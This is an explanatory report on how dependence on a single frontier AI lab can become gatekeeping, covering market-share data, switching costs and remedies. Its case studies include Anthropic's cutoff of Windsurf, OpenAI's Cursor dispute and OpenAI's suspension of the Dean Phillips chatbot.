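# When dependence on one frontier AI model becomes a gatekeeping risk

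## What it means to depend on one AI model

Only a handful of companies, known as labs, train the most capable AI models, which are called frontier models. The best-known labs are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google (which makes Gemini), and most businesses that use their models rent them. For example, a five-person firm that has never trained an AI model might sell a tool that looks for security holes in its customers' software. Each time a customer uploads code, the tool sends it to Claude, gets back a list of likely flaws and shows the list to the customer, who may not know that Claude did the work. If Anthropic stops processing the firm's requests, the tool stops working and the firm has nothing to sell.

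Businesses live with a lot of dependence, but dependence on a frontier model may turn into gatekeeping, which means deciding who can take part in a market or a civic activity by controlling something the participants need. A lab might do this deliberately, to hold back a competitor, or as a side effect of rules meant to keep criminals away from a dangerous tool.

### How a lab serves or refuses a request

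The firm's tool uses Claude through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to a lab's model and receive answers. Labs charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word, and economists count tokens to measure how much work each model does.

Claude is a closed model. Anthropic doesn't release its weights, the numbers learned in training that the model needs to run, so every use depends on a service that someone can switch off. Buying access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft doesn't change this. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a lab selling through several clouds still controls the terms of access and the price.

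Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines. Demirer and colleagues found that at least ten hosting companies offered each of 14 such models in late 2025, while most closed models had a single seller. The lab that made an open-weight model cannot take back copies that users already have.

What the security firm may do with Claude depends on Anthropic's usage policy. A usage policy is a lab's set of rules on who may use its models and for what purposes, and the lab enforces it by contract, by monitoring and by banning accounts. Labs also build safeguards, technical measures that stop or limit a model's help with a forbidden use. Labs differ in which checks they run, but a request from the security tool could go roughly like this:

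1. The request arrives with a key that identifies the firm's account. If the lab has closed the account, the tool gets an error message and nothing more happens.
2. A classifier, which is a smaller program trained to recognize forbidden content, scans the text. Code that contains a working attack looks much the same whether a defender or an attacker sent it, so this firm should expect false alarms.
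3. If the classifier raises no alarm, the model writes an answer. It may still decline, because labs train models to turn down some requests, and another classifier may cut the answer short.
4. If the classifier does raise an alarm, the lab can return a refusal or pass the request to a weaker model. In the second case the firm gets an answer, perhaps a poor one, and unless the lab discloses the switch the firm may put it down to bad luck.
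5. Afterwards the lab can look for patterns across the account's requests, and then warn the firm, slow its service or ban it.

A refusal costs the firm one answer. A ban costs it the product.

A lab can make two other decisions before any of these steps. It may choose not to supply a particular customer or competitor at all, which lawyers call a refusal to deal. Or it may choose a restricted release, giving the model or its full abilities only to organizations it has approved. Either decision could prevent the security firm from ever getting a key.

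### When dependence becomes gatekeeping

Every supplier turns some customers away, and usually nobody needs to care. Dependence on a model becomes gatekeeping when three conditions hold at once:

- **Reliance.** The user's product or work stops, or gets much worse, without the model.
- **No timely substitute.** The user cannot get an adequate replacement before the damage happens.
- **Discretion.** The lab can refuse for reasons of its own choosing, and no contract, law or outside body can make it reverse the decision.

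A firm depends on one AI model when it needs the model for important work, can't switch quickly to another, and could lose access without much notice. The problem changes if any of these conditions is missing. A firm that uses Claude to tidy up its meeting notes would lose an afternoon if it were banned tomorrow. A firm that tests its product on two labs' models every week can move if one of them cuts it off. If a contract guarantees six months' notice, the lab can still end access, but it can't threaten to do so overnight.

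The substitute condition is the hardest to judge because it depends on the switching cost, meaning the money, time and quality lost in moving from one model to another. Pointing the security tool at a different API might take a day. It could take months to find out whether the new model misses flaws that Claude caught, rewrite instructions tuned to Claude and get large customers to approve a new supplier. The user's deadline also matters. A research group with a three-year grant could have time to switch, while a campaign two weeks before an election might not, even if their switching costs were the same.

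The lab offering a replacement must also permit the intended use. If every lab forbids the same use, a market with ten labs offers no more choice for that use than a market with one. This lack of choice is easy to miss when looking at market shares.

A government can also cut off access to a model. In June 2026, a US government order took two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days. A rule that binds only labs would not have helped the users who lost access.

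### How concentrated the market is

According to the most widely quoted figures for 2025, Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on model APIs, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and everyone else 12%. The figures come from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The firm's mid-2025 report measured usage instead of spending and found the same order, with Anthropic at 32%, OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. OpenAI had held half the market at the end of 2023.

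Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, got a different result in a survey of 100 executives at very large companies, published in January 2026 as *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). OpenAI took about 56% of those companies' spending on models, and 78% of them used its models in live products or operations, compared with 44% for Anthropic. The report discloses the firm's stake in OpenAI and says that the sample was not random. Differences between the samples, rather than the investors' interests, could explain much of the gap, because Wang and colleagues left out AI coding startups, which buy a great many tokens and tend to like Claude.

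Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks which AI labs its American business customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. These are shares of firms, not of spending, and they overlap because many firms pay more than one lab.

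Ramp's numbers also have gaps. They miss both free tools, such as Google's Gemini, and AI features inside other software, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The second gap matters a good deal here because the security firm's customers depend on Claude without paying Anthropic, so Ramp would not count them as Anthropic users. Measured adoption therefore probably understates how many organizations would notice if one lab's models went away.

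Revenue is more concentrated than adoption. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. A company in that 1% can presumably negotiate its terms, while a five-person firm accepts the standard ones.

How dominant a supplier looks also depends on whether we count tokens or dollars. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had only about 12% of tokens but roughly half of spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach hundreds of models through one API. Spending is probably the better guide to gatekeeping, since people who pay several times the going rate for a model presumably think the cheaper ones won't do.

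### Whether firms can switch

The most detailed evidence on switching comes from Demirer and colleagues, four economists, two of whom work at Microsoft and one of whom has a post at Amazon. They combined daily token counts from OpenRouter for 2025 with records of individual firms' API use on Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025.

The leading models on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025. The ten most used in December handled about 60% of tokens, and none of them had existed in February. The leading labs changed too. Anthropic reached 50% of tokens early in the year, Google passed 40% by the middle of it, and xAI took a large share from both in late August with a cheap coding model. The market was more concentrated within individual kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which is 10,000 for a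 monopoly. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, about what two or three equal firms would produce.

Open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same score on a combined index of ability tests, but buyers mostly stuck with closed models. According to the study's introduction, the open-weight share of tokens was consistently under 30%, but in the weekly data it was about 25% in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. Demirer and colleagues see two possible explanations for the low demand. The tests may miss real differences in quality, or buyers may value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries and limited customer support. For a firm that has lost access to Claude, an open-weight model is a poor substitute if the quality gap is real, but a better one than its market share suggests if buyers are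 merely wary.

By April 2026, models from Chinese labs that release their weights accounted for more than half of the OpenRouter tokens tracked in Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). But OpenRouter's customers lean towards startups and programmers, so this share doesn't represent ordinary firms. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, only 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI in June 2026 used the platforms that serve open-weight models, and 96.4% of that group also used OpenAI or Anthropic. Firms seem to be adding open-weight models to what they already buy.

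In the Azure records studied by Demirer and colleagues, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month. The share using several roughly doubled between mid-2023 and mid-2025, from about 25% to 50%, but most of those firms still put over 90% of their usage into one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as firms experimenting with a second model without really dividing their work.

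The finding on single-model firms is plausible, but Azure is an awkward place to measure dependence on a lab, since in those years it sold mainly OpenAI's models. A firm that used two versions of GPT counts as using several models, though one lab could cut off both. A firm that bought Claude directly from Anthropic and GPT from Azure counts as using one. The first error understates dependence and the second overstates it, and nobody outside Microsoft can say which is bigger. The 2026 journal version, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter data. Its abstract still includes the results on prices and turnover, but not the one on single-model firms.

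*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) had earlier found a more mixed pattern in two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, and two chat apps on OpenRouter in the spring of 2025. All four sent requests to several models. In both coding apps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second, with several others behind. So an app can be built to keep working if it loses access to one lab's models. Its users might still be unhappy, because an app's requests can be spread across models even if each user sticks to a favourite.

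There is some sign that users stay loyal to one developer's models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its usage grew at the expense of the previous Claude, while usage of rival models barely changed. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 per million input tokens at launch, against $3 for Claude, and scored 72.9% on a coding test where Claude scored 60.4% without extended reasoning. Fradkin can't tell whether this loyalty reflects quality that the tests miss, the brand, or a better fit with particular coding tools.

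More recent figures suggest that businesses are less tied to a single supplier. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of businesses using Anthropic or OpenAI use both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers switched from another AI supplier. Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, calls the cost of switching between the two labs' coding tools minimal. Software that routes each request to a suitable model has become a standard feature of developer platforms, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Wang and colleagues found in a survey that 81% of large companies use or are testing three or more families of models, but they also conclude that switching costs are rising, because companies keep older models in place once they work well enough.

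These claims can probably both be true. A programmer can switch coding assistants in an hour, but a bank that has spent a year checking how one model handles complaints cannot switch that quickly. All of this evidence also concerns people who chose when and how fast to switch, so it is a poor guide to how a firm would cope with losing access on three days' notice.

### Lock-in or healthy competition?

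One could read these facts as a sign of lock-in. Only ten labs sold closed models on OpenRouter in December 2025, no more than in April. Demirer and colleagues explain that data, computing power and expertise limit competition at the frontier and give the existing labs a lot of influence over the market. Two labs now receive most of the business spending that Ramp can see, and many firms rely heavily on one model.

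Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, takes a much more favourable view of the AI market. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) argues that regulators should not act before harm to competition has appeared. He notes that Nokia and BlackBerry once looked unbeatable in mobile phones but collapsed within a few years of the iPhone. He also argues that the AI industry has several suppliers at every level, from chips to finished applications, and that competition gets stronger closer to the end user.

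Barnett focuses mainly on deals between labs and the big cloud companies. Training a frontier model costs billions, so a young lab needs a partner with money and data centers, while the partner gains from the lab's research talent. Barnett considers this an efficient division of labor and argues that the deals have not locked anyone in. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, lost its position as exclusive cloud provider in January 2025, gave up its right of first refusal that October, and has also invested in OpenAI's rivals. Barnett warns that blocking such deals could leave frontier models to the few large companies that can pay for everything themselves.

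The turnover on OpenRouter supports Barnett's point about leaders. If one lab refuses a customer out of commercial spite, another has good reason to take the business, and the quick changes at the top suggest that the replacement might be quite good. But Barnett is writing about investments and cloud contracts, not usage policies. A healthy market helps the security firm much less if all the leading labs restrict the same kind of request, or if one model is much better than the rest at finding flaws. Barnett also stresses that American antitrust law protects consumers from harm to competition and does not protect any particular competitor. That standard may not cover the security firm, because competition could remain healthy even if the firm went out of business while its rivals kept their access.

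Both readings could be right about different users. In the same competitive market, a large company with spare engineers and a widely permitted use faces little risk from any one lab, while a small company whose use alarms several labs can be at serious risk.

### The cost of limiting refusals

Proposed remedies address either a lab's discretion over its model or the lack of a substitute for it. Essential-facilities law limits discretion by allowing a court to order a dominant firm to supply competitors with an input they need and cannot reasonably duplicate. A common-carrier duty limits discretion more broadly by requiring a company to serve everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, as telephone companies must. A neutrality rule is narrower and requires only that a company treat similarly situated customers alike in access, price, speed and quality. Open-weight models provide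 a substitute without limiting the lab's discretion.

A lab can cut off a competitor in the same way it cuts off a criminal, so any remedy that makes it harder to cut off customers will protect some of both. A remedy's misuse risk is the harmful use that becomes easier, or harder to detect, when the remedy limits a lab's freedom to refuse, monitor or withdraw service.

Suppose an attacker opens an account under the name of a security firm. A rule requiring 30 days' notice before any ban would keep an honest five-person firm from collapsing overnight, but it would also give the attacker 30 more days of service. An exception for proven abuse would shorten that, but someone has to decide what counts as proof, and if the lab decides, it regains much of its discretion over bans. If the attacker instead ran an open-weight model on its own machine, the lab would have no account to ban and no log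 that might reveal the attack.

Only the extra harm it would allow counts against a duty to supply, which would force a lab to serve a customer. If an attacker could do the same damage with a model that is already free to download, forcing a lab to serve them adds little. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so the added risk comes mainly from the newest abilities, which are also the ones honest firms most want. Wrongful refusals do damage too, because flaws that a security firm would have found stay in its customers' software, and this is one reason to have a remedy.

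## Windsurf, 2025: a lab cuts off an app that competes with it

Windsurf, a startup formerly called Codeium, sold a code editor with a built-in AI agent that wrote the code when a programmer described a change in ordinary English. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) explain in *AI Neutrality*, a policy proposal from Vanderbilt University, that requests went by default to a version of Claude that Windsurf had fine-tuned, or trained further for its own purposes. Users could pick other labs' models, but Windsurf recommended Claude.

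Anthropic supplied AI models to Windsurf and also competed with it. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Code, a coding agent that does much the same job as Windsurf.

### Less than a week's notice

In early May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. Nobody confirmed the purchase. A month later, Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025), despite its headline.

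Anthropic released Claude 4 later in May. Windsurf got no direct access to it on launch day, unlike competing tools such as Cursor and Devin, according to The American Bazaar. At the start of June, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would withdraw nearly all the capacity it supplied for three older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the "thinking" version of 3.7.

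Windsurf explained the consequences in a public statement, which now appears on a later owner's website as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). The effect depended on what a user paid:

- **Paying users** kept the Claude 3 models, because Windsurf could buy some capacity from other companies that host Claude. It warned them of possible shortages in the short term.
- **Free users and people on a trial** lost direct access to those models. They could still use Claude in Windsurf if they opened their own account with Anthropic and pasted in the key, an arrangement called "bring your own key".
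- **Everyone** got a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Windsurf called a strong alternative.

Windsurf's users, paying or not, could use Claude Sonnet 4 in the app only with their own Anthropic API key. Anthropic would still sell Claude to each of them individually, but it would no longer sell it in bulk to Windsurf.

This matters because a young software company finds its paying users among its free ones. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* called the need for a key a big barrier to entry and predicted that developers would be less likely to choose Windsurf without Claude ready to use. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and that Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry.

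### What Anthropic said

Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan answered questions about the decision at a conference that week. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports two reasons. The main one was the reported sale of Windsurf to OpenAI, because Kaplan thought it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The other was limited computing capacity, which Anthropic was working to expand with new infrastructure from Amazon. Techzine also quotes Kaplan as saying that Anthropic wanted to focus on customers who would be working with it "sustainably" in the future.

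The two reasons are compatible. A supplier that is short of capacity has to limit someone's access, and it makes sense to choose a customer who is probably about to leave. Anthropic may have cut someone off because it was short of capacity, and picked Windsurf because of the reported sale.

Neither reason explains the short notice very well. Bloomberg had reported the sale about a month before Anthropic acted, though The Decoder describes the news as only days old at that point. Anthropic had also already left Windsurf out of the Claude 4 launch. It probably could have given several weeks' warning.

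### How it ended for Windsurf

OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed on 11 July 2025, as Garfinkle (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*. Google then paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of its engineers. On 14 July, Cognition confirmed that it was buying the rest of the company, according to Bowden (2025) in *Windsurf Joins Cognition After Google Hires CEO in $2.4B Deal*. Cognition makes Devin, one of the tools that The American Bazaar had contrasted with Windsurf in June.

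Two days after that, Windsurf announced that all its paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The interruption had lasted about six weeks.

The timing is the best evidence on motive. The lab restored Windsurf's access within two days of the sale to Cognition, after the threat of OpenAI's ownership had gone. Capacity may have grown while access was cut, but it would be quite a coincidence if it became sufficient just then.

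The cutoff's effect on Windsurf's business is much harder to judge. The firm was reportedly agreeing to a sale before it lost Claude, so the cutoff didn't cause it to seek a buyer. Losing its recommended model might have weakened its bargaining position in July, or made no difference.

### January 2026: third-party tools and xAI

Anthropic set two more limits to protect its coding business in one week of January 2026. Most of the details come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*.

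Developers can buy Claude by the token through the API, or pay a flat monthly fee of up to $200 to use it, within certain limits, through Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, sent Anthropic's servers the same identifying information that Claude Code sends, so that users could run OpenCode on a flat-rate subscription. A user of the forum Hacker News estimated that a month of heavy Claude Code use could easily cost over $1,000 at API prices.

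Anthropic blocked outside tools. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said they caused bugs and odd patterns of use that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, and that users then blamed the model. Many developers thought the real reason was cost. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that Anthropic let the tools back in in May 2026, with a separate monthly credit for their use. The developers were probably right, since a separate credit helps control costs but doesn't fix bugs.

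Cost is an ordinary reason for a business to change its terms, but this change favored Anthropic's own product. Claude Code users could pay a flat fee, while users of rival tools had to pay for every token, so a better rival tool could lose customers on price alone.

Anthropic's abuse filters also automatically banned some accounts that the enforcement wasn't aimed at, and the company had to reverse the bans. A lab can evidently use its abuse filters to protect its pricing plans too, and a user banned by mistake can't tell which purpose led to the ban.

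OpenCode recovered quickly. Its team launched a $200 monthly plan that reportedly reached Claude through an enterprise API gateway, and its creator announced that OpenAI would let subscribers to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use their subscriptions inside OpenCode. As Barnett's argument about competition predicts, a rival lab picked up the business that Anthropic had turned away.

Anthropic's other restriction affected xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, which makes the Grok models. Its engineers had been writing code with Claude through Cursor, a code editor much like Windsurf, until Claude stopped responding that week. Tony Wu, a co-founder of xAI, told staff that Cursor had described this as a new Anthropic policy toward all its major competitors. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. Anthropic had already revoked OpenAI's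 API access in August 2025 over its use of Claude to benchmark OpenAI's own models.

The January decision reached further because xAI was not buying from Anthropic directly. Ramzanali and Rajan describe the episode as Anthropic blocking a specific customer of its customer. A contract with an independent app maker therefore doesn't guarantee that everyone who uses the app will keep their access.

Wu expected the cutoff to hurt productivity but also to push xAI to build its own coding models, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) describes allegations that xAI kept training Grok on Claude's answers after the cutoff, perhaps through personal accounts and a coding service called Blackbox AI. If the allegations are true, Anthropic had a good reason for its rule,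 but it didn't work very well.

### Ordinary business or self-interest?

Critics see these episodes as an abuse of power. Ramzanali and Rajan say that labs can exercise a "kill switch" against customers who become competitors, or quietly slow their service down, and they accompany the argument with a draft neutrality law. In a later essay, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, compare labs with the internet providers that blocked or slowed competing phone and video services. (Tom Wheeler used to chair the US telecoms regulator.)

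Anthropic had a conflict of interest, because every programmer who left Windsurf or Cursor was a possible customer for its own coding product, Claude Code. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), a working paper on competition in AI markets, reports that Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year by February 2026 and held 54% of the market for AI programming tools.

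The evidence suggests that Anthropic cut off Windsurf because of a rivalry between labs, rather than to protect Claude Code from competing tools. Cursor and Devin competed with Claude Code just as directly, and they kept their access. Windsurf differed from them in its connection to another lab, and the same is true of xAI.

The capacity explanation also has a real basis, at least for 2026. That May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth and got about eightyfold, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Anthropic was so short of computing power that it rented a good deal from SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February. That growth came well after the Windsurf decision, so it supports the capacity explanation more for the subscription limits than for the events of June 2025.

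SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, which put Cursor in the same company as Grok. By Kaplan's reasoning about Windsurf, it would have been odd for Anthropic to keep selling Claude to Cursor, but Tom Brown, another co-founder, promised more computing power to support Claude there (The State of AI, 2026). IDC (2026), a market research firm, attributes the continued support partly to the companies' ties over computing power and distribution.

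Windsurf lost its supply over an unconfirmed report of a sale to one rival lab, while Cursor's completed sale to another, SpaceX, led to a promise of more. There could be innocent explanations, since Cursor was a much larger customer by then and Anthropic expected to have more capacity. But the most likely reason is that SpaceX had something Anthropic needed and Windsurf didn't. A lab may be sincere about each decision and still refuse mainly the customers that can't withhold anything it needs.

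### The same move with eleven weeks' notice

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI explained that it was not confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It pointed out that after Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

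Cursor's case differed from Windsurf's because Cursor had a custom contract, which gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of owner and set a maximum length of notice. OpenAI gave the maximum, about eleven weeks, but withheld future models from Cursor during that time, including GPT-6 Astra. The notice therefore protected only Cursor's access to the models it already had.

Cursor was also less exposed than Windsurf had been. It said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of its users' traffic, and developers could still have used their own OpenAI keys.

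Nobody lost access. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, and the deal contains stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models' output. If OpenAI was worried that SpaceX would misuse that output, allowing time to negotiate worked better than a cutoff would have, but Windsurf was not given that time.

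### When it pays to serve a rival badly

A lab could hold back a competing app less visibly than by refusing to serve it. It could give the app slower answers, more errors, a shorter limit on how much text the model can read, or later access to new features, and users would blame the app. Besanson works out when this would be profitable.

The model has a single lab that sells access to its AI and also runs an app of its own, in competition with other companies' apps that depend on the same AI. The lab chooses the quality of service for its own app, q_U, and for each rival app, q. Seven other quantities matter:

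- **a** is the weight of the AI's quality in how good an app seems to its users, from 0 to 1. The rest comes from the app maker's own work.
- **m** is the margin the lab earns on customers of its own app.
- **s_U** is the market share of the lab's app.
- **s** is the market share of each rival app.
- **p** is the price a rival pays for access to the API.
- **r** is the chance that a rival enters the market and buys access.
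- **e** is how readily rivals leave when quality falls. If e is 0.5, a 10% cut in quality lowers the chance of keeping a rival by about 5%. If e is 0.03, it lowers that chance by only 0.3%.

Better service costs the lab more to provide, and the cost of each further improvement rises in step with the quality already reached. For its own app, the lab improves the service until the extra profit from new customers no longer covers the extra cost. With costs scaled to keep the algebra short, that gives

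q_U = a·m·s_U(1 − s_U)

The term s_U(1 − s_U) comes from a standard model of how consumers choose between products. It is largest when the app has half the market. An app with almost no users, or almost all of them, gains little from a small improvement.

For a rival's app the lab weighs one benefit against two costs. Better service keeps more rivals paying for the API, which is worth p·r·e/q. Against this, the lab pays for the better service, which costs q, and loses some of its own app's customers to the improved rival, which costs a·m·s_U·s. Setting the benefit equal to the costs and multiplying through by q gives

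q² + (a·m·s_U·s)q = p·r·e

Suppose a = 0.7, m = 0.5, s_U = 0.3, s = 0.1, p = 0.15 and r = 0.5. The lab's own app has a quality of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0735. Quality has no natural unit, so only comparisons between quality values are meaningful.

If rivals leave readily, with e = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.0375 and the rival's quality is about 0.19, which is higher than the lab's own. A real lab runs both services on the same machines and is unlikely to give itself the worse one, and Besanson allows for a penalty that rules this out. The result is best read as meaning that the lab has no reason to degrade the rival's service, because it would lose too much API revenue.

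If the rival is locked in, with e = 0.03, the right-hand side falls to 0.00225 and the rival's quality falls to about 0.04, a little over half the quality the lab gives itself. The threshold is an e of roughly 0.08.

Most of the damage in this example comes from the lock-in, which would tempt any supplier to save money on a customer who won't leave, rather than from the lab's wish to win customers for its own app. If we set m to zero, so that the lab earns nothing from an app of its own, the locked-in rival still gets only about 0.047. Competition with the lab's app lowers that by about another tenth. The conflict of interest matters more against a large rival, and one with 30% of the market would get about 0.034.

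Besanson also considers that a lab might treat all app makers well at first to attract them, then let quality slip once they have built their products around its model and would find it expensive to move. Software that lets an app switch between several labs' models raises e, and Besanson accepts that the temptation is weaker where such software is common.

### How far the model fits

Windsurf already offered several labs' models and could point users to Gemini within days, so it doesn't look like a locked-in customer. Based on the numbers above, Anthropic should have wanted to serve it well.

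The equation can be stretched to cover this case by setting a low r. If OpenAI was about to own Windsurf, the firm would probably have moved to OpenAI's models however well Anthropic treated it, so Anthropic could expect little future revenue from it. Cutting r from 0.5 to 0.05 while keeping e at 0.5 lowers the rival's quality to about 0.056, below the lab's own. Kaplan made roughly the same point when he spoke of customers who would stay "sustainably". But Besanson's model contains only one lab, so it leaves out Anthropic's most obvious motive in 2025, which was to avoid helping OpenAI.

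The model is more useful as a warning about what could happen to the remaining apps. Besanson found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than other tools built on its API. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 was getting worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson leaves the question open, because a capacity shortage or a change in what people asked Claude to do could have produced the same complaints.

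An audit could settle such questions. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a lab's own app and its API at the same time of day, over several months, and comparing speed, errors and limits. The comparison would be rough, because the app adds instructions and tools that the API doesn't include. Nobody has published such a systematic audit, so an app maker who suspects bad treatment has little evidence.

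### Who decided, and what was left to use

In each of these disputes, the lab made the decision alone, and the customer's only protection was its contract and the alternatives it could buy. Windsurf's case came closest to gatekeeping. Windsurf relied heavily on Claude and could not reverse the decision, but it kept its product running with Gemini and with Claude from other hosts.

| Case | Who decided | Stated reason | Notice | Substitute |
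|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Anthropic | Reported sale to OpenAI; limited capacity | Less than a week | Claude from other hosts, users' own keys, Gemini |
| OpenCode and similar tools, January 2026 | Anthropic | Bugs and usage it could not diagnose | None reported | Claude at API prices, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex |
| xAI's use of Claude in Cursor, January 2026 | Anthropic | Policy toward major competitors, according to Cursor | None reported | Other models, including xAI's own |
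| Cursor, August 2026 | OpenAI | Doubt that SpaceX would keep to its terms | About 11 weeks; OpenAI later dropped the plan | Claude, Grok, users' own keys |

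## Campaign bots and the Pentagon: usage policies as political rules

Windsurf and Cursor ran into trouble over who owned them or might soon own them. Usage policies can also shut out customers because of what they want to do with a model, and some of those uses are political. A lab that forbids the use of its model for campaigning or in autonomous weapons is setting rules for elections and war. In January 2024, OpenAI enforced such a rule against a small election project days before a vote. In February 2026, the US government responded to two of Anthropic's rules by trying to shut the company out of federal business.

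### The Dean Phillips bot

Dean Phillips, a congressman from Minnesota, ran against President Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination in 2024. We Deserve Better, a super PAC that supported Phillips, hired the startup Delphi to build Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated him. (A super PAC may spend unlimited amounts on an election but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate.) Dean.Bot used OpenAI's technology to answer voters' questions on a website with a disclaimer that they were talking to an AI tool and not to Phillips.

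OpenAI had published its approach to the 2024 elections days earlier. It barred applications for political campaigning and lobbying until it knew more about how persuasive its models could be. It also barred chatbots that pretend to be real people, such as candidates. On 19 January, four days before the New Hampshire primary, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account. It told The Washington Post that the developer had knowingly broken its rules against campaigning and against impersonating someone without consent.

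After the Post asked about OpenAI's rules, the super PAC told Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source models, and Dean.Bot briefly ran without OpenAI. Delphi still took the bot down once OpenAI suspended the account. Phillips lost New Hampshire to a write-in campaign for Biden by more than 40 points, so the bot would hardly have changed the result.

The rule on consent is easy to defend, because a bot that makes up a candidate's positions misinforms voters even if it carries a disclaimer. (Consent would also have been awkward to get, given the ban on coordination.) The rule on campaigning is harder to defend, because it would have stopped even a bot that Phillips built himself to explain his own platform, and a challenger with little money probably gains more from such a cheap tool than an incumbent does.

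### What the labs forbid in campaigns

The three biggest labs went into the midterm year with quite different rules:

- **OpenAI** kept its ban. Its usage policies of October 2025 forbid "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". They don't define campaigning, so a volunteer who asks ChatGPT to polish a leaflet may be breaking them.
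- **Anthropic** loosened its rules. It used to forbid all lobbying and campaign content. Since September 2025 it has forbidden only uses that are "deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or involve voter and campaign targeting". Anthropic said users had complained that the blanket ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing.
- **Google** has no general ban on campaigning in its policy of December 2024. It forbids impersonating someone without disclosure in order to deceive, and "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes" made for the same purpose.

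Under these rules, a campaign that OpenAI turns away can write its speeches with Claude or Gemini. Google might even have allowed Dean.Bot, since it disclosed that it was a bot. Deceptive uses are the only ones all three labs ban, and few people would want to protect those.

The models themselves rarely refuse political requests. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness that used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite political sides. Meta's Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 3%, while Grok 4 almost never refused. The rankings should be read with some caution because Anthropic was testing its own product against its rivals' and used a Claude model as the grader. The prompts also asked for things like arguments and essays, not campaign leaflets.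 Still, refusal rates this low suggest that enforcing a ban on campaigning depends mostly on the contract and on whether the lab notices a breach.

Campaigns had plenty of access to AI. Groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms, according to a count that Nieman Lab reported. That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

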